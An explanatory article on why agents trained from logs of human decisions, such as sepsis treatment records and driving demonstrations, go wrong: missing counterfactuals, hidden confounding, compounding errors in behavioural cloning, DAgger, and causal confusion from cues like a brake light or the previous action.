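# What agents learn wrongly from historical records of human decisions

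## How a log of human decisions becomes training data

Many software agents learn to make decisions from logs of decisions people have made. Hospitals keep records of the treatments clinicians ordered, lenders of their approvals and refusals, car makers of how drivers steered and braked, and companies of the replies their staff wrote to customers. A log contains situations, the decision somebody made in each one and, sometimes, what followed. Developers use logs because the data already exist and because an agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes that affect people, which is usually unacceptable in a hospital or on a road.

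A developer can train the agent to copy the logged decisions, or try to improve on them by having the agent learn from the logged outcomes which decisions turned out best. Both approaches can go wrong even when the log is enormous and accurate, because people chose their actions for reasons, wrote down only some of those reasons, and never found out what the other choices would have led to.

### One entry, from the bedside to the training set

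A patient in intensive care has sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A doctor looks at the patient, reads the monitor, hears from the nurse how the last few hours went, and decides to give more intravenous fluid and a small dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor has already taken in more information than any database will hold.

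*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes how hospital records become a research dataset. MIMIC-IV covers emergency and intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, including 73,181 intensive-care stays. A bedside system holds infusions and charted observations. A separate order system holds what staff ordered and when, but little other detail. Trained coders add diagnoses for billing after reading the signed notes, and scripts merge all of this into tables. Death dates come from hospital records and the state registry, but the database leaves out deaths more than one year after the patient's last discharge. Nobody built these systems for research, and Johnson and colleagues call routinely collected data "often sporadic and noisy" because staff put care ahead of data quality.

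Clinical notes can be wrong about what the doctor did. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, had observers shadow nine emergency physicians through 180 patient encounters and then compared the charts with what the observers saw and heard. Observation confirmed only 38.5% of the body systems whose symptoms the physicians documented having reviewed, and 53.2% of the documented examinations that observers could check. The first figure counts a stock phrase (all other systems negative) as a claim to have covered all 14 systems, and rises to 54.2% without it. Unsupported entries were less common for examinations related to the patient's complaint. For patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33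 examinations of the ears, nose and throat. A colleague reading the chart would probably discount the boilerplate, but a learning algorithm receives it in the same format as the accurate entries.

Researchers then have to turn the chart into rows. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, a system for recommending sepsis treatment that Matthieu Komorowski's team described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). The team extracted 48 variables per patient, divided up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis into four-hour steps, and defined the action as the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose within each step. The model was rewarded when a patient survived and penalized when one died. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues gave more detail in a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment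 strategies for sepsis* (2019). The model has 750 possible patient states, and its reward depends on survival to 90 days. They concede that four-hour steps are "quite coarse", and report that one of their databases contained over 10,000 different free-text labels for prescriptions of a single drug, norepinephrine.

The decision at three in the morning might become state 412, a fluid dose, a vasopressor dose, next state 388, and eventually the outcome "alive". State 412 can include two patients whom the doctor would have told apart at a glance. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a logged action may be an order rather than a delivered treatment, and that a convenient outcome may be a poor proxy for benefit to the patient.

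### Copying the choices, or learning from the outcomes

Here x is the situation as recorded in the log, a is the action and y is the outcome. A policy, usually written π(a | x), is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. The behaviour policy is the rule by which the people in the log chose their actions. In a hospital, it blends the habits of everyone who worked a shift there. The behaviour policy is usually unknown, and an analyst can only estimate it from how often each action appears with each x.

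Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict the human's action a from the recorded information x, then lets the model act on its predictions. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), which traces the method to work by Pomerleau in 1988, gives the objective as choosing the policy π that maximises the average of log π(a | x) over the logged decisions. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the policy that scores best matches the logged frequencies. If clinicians treated 70% of the patients whose records match x, the model gives treatment a probability of 0.7. The objective doesn't include outcomes, so the method assumes, as Kevin Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that an expert produced the data.

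Offline reinforcement learning does not rely on that assumption. The aim is to maximise reward without new trials, and the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the task as learning the best policy one can from a fixed log. Each entry now needs a reward r and the next situation x′ in addition to x and a. Most methods use the action value, or Q-value. Q(x, a) is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation x and following a given policy from then on, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. An agent with the right Q-values for the best policy would take the action with the highest value in each situation. If there is only one decision to make, Q(x, a) is the expected outcome of taking action a in situation x, and the obvious estimate is the average outcome among logged cases with that x and a.

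Learning from a log of human decisions is appealing because the agent might do better than the people who made them. The abstract of the 2018 AI Clinician paper describes the clinicians' decisions in the data as mostly suboptimal and reports a higher average value for the system's choices. But that value is estimated from logged data, and Komorowski and colleagues state that they never tested the system on patients.

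### Three gaps and the assumptions that fill them

A log of human decisions has three gaps: selection, missing counterfactuals and confounding. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, addresses each gap with an assumption.

Selection means that people's own choices determined what got into the log. Those choices determined which actions appear and also which situations, because a patient's treatment today affects their condition tomorrow. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes this in its definition of the problem, in which the logged situations come from the distribution that the behaviour policy produces. In lending, the choices also determine which outcomes exist, since only an approved applicant can repay or default (the problem of selective labels).

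The corresponding assumption is overlap, also known as positivity: for every action the new policy would take, the log must include similar situations in which people sometimes took that action. Miguel Hernán and James Robins give a simple example of its failure in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). If doctors transplant a heart into every patient in critical condition, the data contain no untreated critical patients, so nobody can work out from the data how such patients would have fared without a transplant. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) concludes that nobody should expect to find a brilliant treatment policy in retrospective data if clinicians never tried it. To address this problem, the AI Clinician's designers restricted the system to actions that clinicians took relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of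 the logged decisions matched the recommended one, but in the other 237 states, 5% or fewer did.

Counterfactual outcomes are missing from the log even if doctors assign treatment by coin toss. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without, and the log can contain at most one of them. The other is the counterfactual outcome. *Causal Inference: A Tale of Three Frameworks* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) therefore treats causal inference as a missing-data problem. Collecting more data doesn't fill in the missing outcomes, because each new patient adds at least one more. A learner can only use the outcomes of untreated patients to estimate what would have happened to treated patients without treatment, and vice versa.

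Learning the effects of actions from such a log requires the consistency assumption that if a patient received action a, the recorded outcome equals Y(a), the outcome that patient would have under a. This assumption can fail when one label covers several different treatments. In the AI Clinician's data, a litre of fluid given over twenty minutes and a litre given over four hours are recorded as the same action. If their effects differ, "the outcome of giving a litre" has no single value.

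The third gap, confounding, is the most troublesome. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both the human's action and what follows. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of road or weather conditions that affect both whether a driver brakes and whether an accident happens. In medicine, the usual hidden confounder is the doctor's overall impression of the patient. Ordinary methods for learning the effects of actions from the log assume no hidden confounding, meaning that among cases with the same recorded x, which action the person took carries no information about the potential outcomes. Causal inference texts also call this assumption exchangeability or ignorability, and write it A ⊥ Y(a) | X.

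An analyst can partly check overlap by counting cases, but counting can't check for hidden confounding. Hernán and Robins explain that such a check would have to compare how patients who received treatment *a* did with how the other patients would have done under *a*, which was never observed because they didn't receive it. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* that the assumption of no hidden confounding "is rarely true" of clinical records.

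The assumptions of overlap and no hidden confounding are also hard to satisfy together. Recording more variables makes hidden confounding less likely, but it splits the log into smaller groups of similar cases, and some of those groups will contain only one action. Overlap also requires doctors to have treated patients who look alike on paper differently. That variation is useful if it came from habit or from which doctor was on shift, but it is confounded if doctors were responding to something the log doesn't record, such as one patient looking worse. The data alone can't show which was the case. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* recommends working with practitioners to verify that the log contains the information that guides their decisions, which seems the least one should do before training anything on it.

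### Observing a treatment and setting one

Confounding makes P(y | x, a) differ from P(y | x, do(a)). The first is the probability of outcome y among logged cases in which somebody chose action a in situation x. The second is the probability of y in situation x if something outside the old process sets the action to a. Wang and colleagues describe the do-operation as replacing the rule that used to produce the action with a constant and leaving everything else alone. Deploying an agent does much the same, since it replaces the clinician's rule with the agent's own.

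Let u be the unrecorded factor. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, set the two quantities side by side for expected rewards, and for probabilities they read:

P(y | x, a) = Σ P(y | x, a, u) × P(u | x, a)

P(y | x, do(a)) = Σ P(y | x, a, u) × P(u | x)

Both sums run over the values of u and differ only in their weights. The first weights each value by how common it is among the people who got action a, while the second uses how common it is among everybody in situation x. If the human's choice depended on u, these weights generally differ, so a correct average of the log can be an incorrect prediction of what the agent's own action will do.

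For example, suppose a log covers 1,000 patients whose records look identical. Half are severely ill and half mildly ill. The clinicians can tell which patients are which, but nobody records it. The clinicians treat 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Treatment raises survival from 40% to 60% among severe patients and from 90% to 95% among mild ones. Each cell below gives the number of patients and, after the arrow, the average number who survive, which need not be a whole number.

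| | Severe, treated (60%) | Severe, untreated (40%) | Mild, treated (95%) | Mild, untreated (90%) | Survivors | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients in the log | 450 → 270 | – | 50 → 47.5 | – | 317.5 of 500 | 63.5% |
| Untreated patients in the log | – | 50 → 20 | – | 450 → 405 | 425 of 500 | 85% |
| Clinicians' own policy | 450 → 270 | 50 → 20 | 50 → 47.5 | 450 → 405 | 742.5 of 1,000 | 74.25% |
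| Clone, treats a random half | 250 → 150 | 250 → 100 | 250 → 237.5 | 250 → 225 | 712.5 of 1,000 | 71.25% |
| Value learner, treats nobody | – | 500 → 200 | – | 500 → 450 | 650 of 1,000 | 65% |
| Treat everyone | 500 → 300 | – | 500 → 475 | – | 775 of 1,000 | 77.5% |

A learner that estimates action values by averaging gets 63.5% survival with treatment and 85% without. No recorded feature distinguishes the patients, so it withholds treatment from all of them, and 65% survive instead of the predicted 85%. In the notation above, P(survive | treat) is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.635, because nine in ten treated patients were severe cases, whereas P(survive | do(treat)) is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775. Without treatment, the corresponding probabilities are 0.85 and 0.65. Treatment therefore raises survival by 12.5 percentage points, but in the log it appears to lower it by 21.5. Adding more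 patients to the log would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

The log records that clinicians treated half of these patients but contains nothing the clone can use to predict which half, so the clone treats half at random. Its treatment rate matches the log exactly, but it treats 200 fewer severe patients and 200 more mild ones than the clinicians did. As a result, 40 more severe patients die and 10 more mild patients survive, which lowers overall survival from 74.25% to 71.25%.

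The clinicians were not optimal either. Treating everyone would have saved another 32.5 patients, but the value learner moved in the opposite direction. With these numbers, copying the clinicians does much less damage than learning from outcomes, but only because the clinicians were fairly good. If their habits had been harmful, a clone would have preserved much of the harm.

Adding a severity column to the log would fix most of this. A clone would then treat 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, matching the clinicians' 74.25%. A value learner would compare patients of the same severity, estimate that treatment works better in both groups, and treat everyone. Overlap holds because both groups include treated and untreated patients, but the data are thin, with only 50 untreated severe patients and 50 treated mild ones.

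Without that column, no algorithm can recover the answer from these data alone. Suppose that at a second hospital all 1,000 patients are equally ill, the clinicians decide by coin toss, and the treatment lowers survival from 85% to 63.5%. On average, its log would be identical to the first hospital's, with 500 patients treated, 500 untreated, and the same number of survivors in each group as at the first hospital. Yet withholding treatment is the right policy at the second hospital, and would give 85% survival there. Choosing between the two explanations requires information from outside the log, such as the clinicians' account of how they decided, a trial, or a defensible limit on how strongly an unrecorded factor could have influenced their choices.

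## Why small copying errors grow when the agent acts

The worked example above had one decision per patient. Treating a patient over several days, driving a car or holding a conversation takes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the next situation. A clone that gives slightly too much fluid at noon changes the patient's condition at four o'clock, possibly to one unlike any in the log. This difference between the situations in the log and those the agent meets when it acts is called distribution shift.

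Logs of competent people prepare an agent badly for distribution shift, because competent people rarely get into trouble. A good driver seldom drifts onto the verge, so a record of good driving contains few examples of steering back from it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, demonstrated the problem with a racing game. A human steered a kart around a track floating in space, and a simple model learned to predict the joystick position from the screen image. The model's kart kept falling off. More laps from the human didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and the model learned nothing from them about recovering. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The model trained to copy it often got stuck against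 an obstacle, a position the expert never got into.

### What a 1% error rate costs

Suppose a task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let e be the chance, at each step, that the clone's action differs from the expert's in the situations the expert reaches. If a mistake can't be undone, every step from the first mistake onward may be lost. The first mistake falls on step t with probability at most e, and costs at most the T − t + 1 steps that remain. Adding up over all the steps gives

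expected loss ≤ e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2

which is of order eT². Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived this quadratic growth, and there are tasks on which cloning really does this badly.

If the agent corrects each mistake at once, it loses only the step on which it erred, and the expected loss is eT. Now let k be the most that a single mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra loss is then at most keT, provided e is the error rate in the situations the *agent* reaches. This condition matters because a recoverable mistake adds little loss only if the agent knows how to recover, and cloning limits the error rate only in situations the expert reached.

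If an agent errs independently with probability e = 0.01 at each of T = 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If errors are permanent, the agent has gone wrong by step t with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and summing this over the 100 steps gives an average of about 37 lost steps. If the agent corrects each error at once, it loses about 1 step on average.

| Error rate per step | Steps | Chance of any error | Steps lost, errors permanent | Steps lost, errors corrected at once |
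|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 37.2 | 1 |
| 1% | 200 | 87% | 114.3 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18% | 18.8 | 0.2 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the permanent loss, as the formula predicts. At 1%, the loss grows more slowly because an agent can't lose more steps than the task has.

A developer who tests the clone on held-out log entries would measure 99% agreement in both of the top rows, whether or not errors are permanent. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success when the robot acts (*Physical AI*, 2026). The number of steps also depends on how long the developer makes each step. The AI Clinician's four-hour steps allow at most about 18 decisions per patient, whereas the kart model steered five times a second and made 100 decisions in 20 seconds.

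### Asking the expert about the agent's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the missing examples by letting the agent get into trouble:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first model on the resulting log.
2. The agent acts using that model, and the system records every situation it reaches. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor model doesn't spend the whole session stuck in one place.
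3. The expert labels each recorded situation with the action they would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data and retrains the model on the whole set.
5. The agent acts again with the new model, and so on. At the end, the developer keeps whichever version did best in validation.

The training data now come from the agent's own situations, so the keT bound applies. With enough rounds, at least one of the models does worse than the expert by at most keT plus a constant, where e is the error rate of the best single model on all the situations collected. This doesn't help if k is as large as T, which can happen when even an expert couldn't recover from the agent's mistake, such as driving off a cliff.

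In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never after 15. DAgger helped less with handwriting recognition, where the model reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. It raised the share of characters read correctly from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong guess in this task changes only a small part of the next input, so there was less distribution shift to fix.

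DAgger also gives the model more labels, which could explain the improvement by itself. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tests this explanation on a robot that retrieves objects from clutter. A model trained on 26,373 labels from the teacher's runs succeeded in 66.7% of attempts. A model trained on the same number of labels from situations the student had reached succeeded in 87.8%. Adding more labels from the teacher's runs did help, unlike in the racing game, but about four times as many (111,555) raised success only to 78.8%.

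DAgger demands a lot from the expert, who has to be available throughout training and judge situations they would normally have avoided. A driver labelling steering angles also has to work without feeling the car respond, which Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues describe as cognitively challenging in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021). Some variants ask the expert fewer questions. SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict whether a situation is safe enough for the agent to handle, and other variants ask only about situations unlike the existing data (*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, 2025).

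The larger obstacle for anyone starting from a log is that somebody has to let a half-trained agent act. That is fine in a video game, but in a hospital it requires either a good simulator or exposing patients to the agent's mistakes, which developers turned to logs to avoid.

### When longer tasks need no more data

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that, at least under certain assumptions, many researchers were too pessimistic in taking the quadratic bound to mean that cloning is a poor choice for long tasks. The paper assumes that the developer trains the clone with the logarithmic objective given earlier and that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. It also assumes that the same model handles every step, so longer tasks don't require a larger set of candidates, and that the total reward for an episode is at most R, however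 long the episode lasts.

Suppose too that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

where n is the number of logged episodes and M is the number of candidate policies. T does not appear. With a million candidates, R = 1 and δ = 5%, about 14,000 episodes bring the shortfall down to 0.01, whether an episode has ten steps or ten thousand.

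The proof works with whole episodes instead of single steps. If the expert and the clone start from the same situation and face the same random events, they pass through identical situations until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whether the expert or the clone is in control. The clone loses nothing in an episode without a disagreement, so its expected loss is at most R times the chance of a disagreement, and that chance shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

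This doesn't contradict the arithmetic above, because an error rate of 1% per step could mean either that 63% of 100-step episodes contain an error or that 1% of episodes are wrong from start to finish. The older bound must cover the first case. Foster and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a clone trained on enough episodes will rarely depart from the expert at all.

If reward accumulates at every step, so that R grows with T, the shortfall grows linearly with T instead of quadratically. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method of asking the expert for labels during training can improve on this for every set of candidate policies.

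Their experiments mostly fit the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow noticeably as episodes lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. It did grow in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex model. But the experts were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so an exact match was possible.

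A human expert's policy usually isn't among the candidates a clone can learn, because the expert has information the clone lacks. A clinician can see the patient, for example, when the clone has only 48 variables to work from. If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert at some rate e₀ per step, the guarantee for a clone trained to minimise the number of mismatches gains an extra term of order R × T × e₀, so it again depends on the task length T. More data won't remove this term. Human experts are also inconsistent. When their choices vary and reward accumulates at every step, the number of episodes needed can grow with T², and live labelling can't fix that in general either.

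Two results from 2026 identify further cases in which asking the expert does help. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who slips with some probability at each step, and a learner that must match the expert without the slips. Once slips are more frequent than about one per episode, the number of logged episodes needed grows exponentially with the episode length T. For example, if the expert slips on 5% of steps and an episode has 100 steps, only 0.95¹⁰⁰ of the logged episodes, or about one in 170, contain no slip. The log therefore has very little information about the situations a careful expert would reach late in an episode. If the agent can ask the same slip-prone expert what to do in the situations the agent itself reaches, the number of episodes it needs grows only polynomially with T.

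Sriraman and colleagues tested this with language models on school-level mathematics problems and on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, where the expert's answers were corrupted 20% of the time. Learning from the expert's feedback on the model's own attempts worked far better than cloning when the expert was noisy, and about as well when it wasn't. This seems relevant to any log of written answers, since people often make typos and arithmetic mistakes.

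*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies models too small to reproduce the expert's behaviour. It proves that a learner that can question the expert only needs to represent the expert's action values, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy. For example, an expert may use a complicated private rule to choose between two equally good routes, and a learner that only has to match the expert's results can ignore that rule. A learner that has only a log can't do this in general. In the paper's experiments, the interactive method had the largest advantage when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

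### Steering angles, doses and other continuous actions

The argument about whole episodes works only if the clone can match the expert's action exactly. This makes sense for words or chess moves, but not for a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example where a learner estimates a smooth function from n points. Its average error falls to about 1/n, but it still gets the exact value wrong essentially every time. Rounding the angles would make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can also grow.

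On some tasks, the clone's error in action provably grows at least as fast as 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. This is surprising because the systems are stable, so the effect of a small push dies away both on its own and when the expert is in control. The expert is also smooth and consistent. The result covers any clone that follows a smooth rule with no memory, apart from random noise that doesn't depend on the situation. It holds however the developer trained the clone, including by offline reinforcement learning.

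The clone gets into difficulty because it doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single number x that the agent should keep near zero. With illustrative numbers, the rule is

next x = s × 1.1 × x + a

where a is the agent's action and s is either +1 or −1. The expert knows s and cancels any deviation immediately, so the log shows x sitting at zero and gives no clue to the sign. Near zero, any smooth rule looks like a = g × x for some number g, which means that each step multiplies x by either 1.1 + g or −1.1 + g. Choosing g = −1.1 is perfect if s is +1, but if s is −1 the deviation more than doubles at every step. No value of g makes both multipliers smaller than 1.1 in size. A tiny initial error therefore grows exponentially for at least one of the two signs.

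Other kinds of policy avoid this problem. An agent with a memory could observe what its first action does and work out s. An agent without one could alternate between g = 1.1 and g = −1.1, since one of them will bring x to zero. Something similar may explain why robots often do better when they carry out several actions in a row before looking again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual justification, that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound.

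Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their stable but difficult systems. As training went on, the ordinary clone's error on held-out expert data fell, while its error when controlling the system rose. Eventually random actions did better than any of the learned policies, because the system was stable enough to recover from random pushes but not from a clone that kept correcting in the wrong direction. Policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time did much better than the ordinary clone.

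The results are worse if the system is unstable without the expert. On some such tasks, the error grows like 2ᵀ, whatever the learning method or type of policy. At that rate, an error of one part in a million grows about a millionfold in 20 steps. These theorems prove that such tasks exist, but not that they are typical. The walking task that Foster and colleagues used also had continuous actions and showed no such growth.

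Better data can prevent the problem. If the expert's situations are sufficiently spread out, and the expert reliably brings the system back under control, the error of ordinary cloning grows only in proportion to T. Random disturbances can provide this spread. A log in which gusts of wind push the car about and the driver steers back is more useful than a log of the same driver on a calm day. But the disturbance has to come from outside the recorded action. If the driver nods off and drifts, the log records the drift as an action to copy.

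### Telling easy tasks from hard ones

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation tasks into three regimes by whether the model can match the expert and whether the expert's situations include the ones the agent will reach. C is the largest ratio, over all situations, of how often the agent visits a situation to how often the expert did. A situation that takes up 1% of the agent's time and 0.1% of the expert's has a ratio of 10. C measures a form of overlap, applied to situations instead of actions.

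| Regime | Can the model match the expert? | Did the expert visit the agent's situations? | Extra cost of cloning | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Less important | Approaches zero | More data of the same kind |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, at least occasionally | At most C × keT, or eT² if smaller | The existing log and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not all of them | Up to eT² | Labels from the expert on the agent's situations |

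With k = 1, e = 0.01, T = 100 and C = 10, the middle row gives a bound of 10 lost steps. Spencer and colleagues propose a way to remove the factor C without consulting the expert again. The developer runs the agent in a simulator to see which situations it reaches, gives more weight to log entries from situations that the agent visits more often than the expert did, and retrains. This works only if the log has some entries from those situations and the estimated ratios of agent visits to expert visits are accurate.

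Spencer and colleagues also found that the standard benchmarks for imitation learning were mostly easy. With 25 expert episodes, plain cloning scored 5,349 to the expert's 5,496 on a walking task, and 4,605 to the expert's 4,487 on a running task. It scored clearly below the expert on only one of seven tasks, which involved a four-legged robot and had widely varying scores. A good result on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a cloned policy will work on a road or in a hospital.

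Driving has a stronger feedback loop than these benchmarks. A driver who is braking is usually still braking a moment later, so a model that gets the previous action as input can predict the log very well by repeating it. An agent that learns to do this will keep braking once it brakes by mistake. Spencer and colleagues consider this a case of distribution shift, while others attribute it to causal confusion, the subject of the next section.

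Logs of human decisions will seldom fall in the easy regime, because people act on things the log leaves out. Whether they fall in the middle or the hard regime depends on C. Nobody can calculate C from the log alone, because it depends on where the agent will go, so somebody has to run the agent, either in a simulator they trust or in the world.

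## Copying what accompanies a decision instead of its cause

Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and a developer trains a model to imitate the driver using video that shows both the road and the dashboard. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses this example to introduce causal confusion, in which a copied policy relies on features that accompany the human's action but did not cause it. The model can predict the driver's braking well from the light, because a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking the next. But when the model drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, and it brakes only when the light is on, so it doesn't stop for pedestrians. A model trained on the same video with the dashboard covered drives better, even though it has less information.

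The wrong rule can match the driver on almost every frame. Suppose the camera records ten frames a second, and the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute. Each minute then has 600 frames, with the brake pressed in 30 of them. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the frames where the driver starts braking and lets go. It agrees with the driver on the other 598 frames, or 99.7%. A clone that responds to pedestrians but misjudges 1% of frames would score lower, although it would be much safer.

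In the log, P(brake | light on) is 29/30, or 97%. If a mechanic wired the light to stay on, the driver would ignore it and still brake in 30 of 600 frames. In the do-notation from earlier, P(brake | do(light on)) is therefore 5%.

### The previous action as a common cause

De Haan and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph. The situation at time t is divided into features, such as the pedestrian's position and the state of the light. The previous situation and action affect all of these features, but only some features, including the pedestrian's position but not the light, affect the driver's present action. The light and the action are still correlated in the log because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. A pedestrian stepped out and the driver braked, so the light is now on, and the driver is still braking because the pedestrian is still in the road. The previous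 situation and action are therefore confounders, though they may be fully recorded, unlike the hidden confounders described earlier.

Testing the clone on held-out log entries doesn't expose the fault, because the light accompanies the same driver's braking there too. This correlation fails only when the clone drives and its own actions control the light. Causal confusion therefore causes errors through distribution shift, so the previous section's two explanations of why the clone keeps braking are compatible.

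With a large enough log, a clone should in principle learn the driver's true rule, which is right on all 600 frames, rather than the light rule, which is right on only 598. Foster and colleagues proved their guarantee for whole episodes, and the light rule goes wrong in every episode in which the driver starts to brake. But real clones rarely match a human on every frame. Recognising a pedestrian in a video is hard, and a clone can get nearly the full score just by reading the light, which is easy. A developer can at least score the clone separately on the frames where the driver's action changed, since the light rule gets all of those wrong.

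### More information and worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested this idea by giving clones extra information that should have been harmless. In MountainCar, where a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they added the expert's previous action to the numbers the clone received. In three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown), they printed a symbol for the previous action on the screen. Control clones received random noise in place of the previous action or, in the Atari games, the unaltered screen. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and all the clones had the same network design and learned from the same demonstrations.

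Every clone made almost no errors on held-out data. With more demonstrations, the control clones approached the expert's score. The clones that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match them, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the control clones did, but played worse.

The printed symbol is artificial, but developers might well give a self-driving car a record of its recent movements. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), for which Dequan Wang and others ran an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two clones with the same design drove from overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions.

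| Input to the clone | Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The clone with history predicted the log better, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The results vary widely, especially for collisions, and were not attributed to causal confusion in the original experiment. But ordinary overfitting seems unlikely to explain them, because it would have made the held-out predictions worse.

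A visible scoreboard can also lead to causal confusion. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) trained one clone on ordinary Pong and another on Pong with the score covered up. The clone trained with the score visible did poorly in tests both with and without the score, while the other did well in both.

### Clones that repeat their last action

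A clone can often work out the previous action without being given it, because two successive video frames show how the car just moved. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A clone that always repeats the previous action predicts every frame correctly except the one where the driver moves from the brake to the throttle, but on the road it never sets off. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem, and self-driving car researchers call the case where the car stays stopped the inertia problem.

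The copycat problem should arise when a person's successive actions are strongly correlated and the clone can infer past actions from its input. Hospital logs probably meet both conditions, since a patient's vasopressor dose in one four-hour step is often close to the dose in the step before.

Wen and colleagues looked for the problem in six simulated robots by training a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In Hopper, the squared prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. For a humanoid robot, it was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. The clones that were most repetitive compared with their experts also tended to score worst, although six tasks is a small sample. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the previous movement,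 and some clones controlling a running robot never moved from their starting position.

A single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so removing the history to fix the copycat problem can make a clone worse, although earlier driving experiments often got their best results from a single frame. In five of the six robot tasks, clones with history scored higher than clones without it, even though they had the copycat problem. The running robot averaged 820 points with history and −38 without it.

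### Repairs and what they assume

Statistical methods for finding causes in recorded data don't solve the problem. A standard method checks whether a feature helps to predict the action once the analyst knows the previous situation and action. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar. By themselves, the two real causes of the expert's action carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about it, and the irrelevant previous action carried 0.654. After accounting for the previous situation and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits. An analyst would conclude that the expert was responding to none of the three. The real causes are the car's position and speed, which follow exactly from its earlier position, speed and action, so observing them adds no information.

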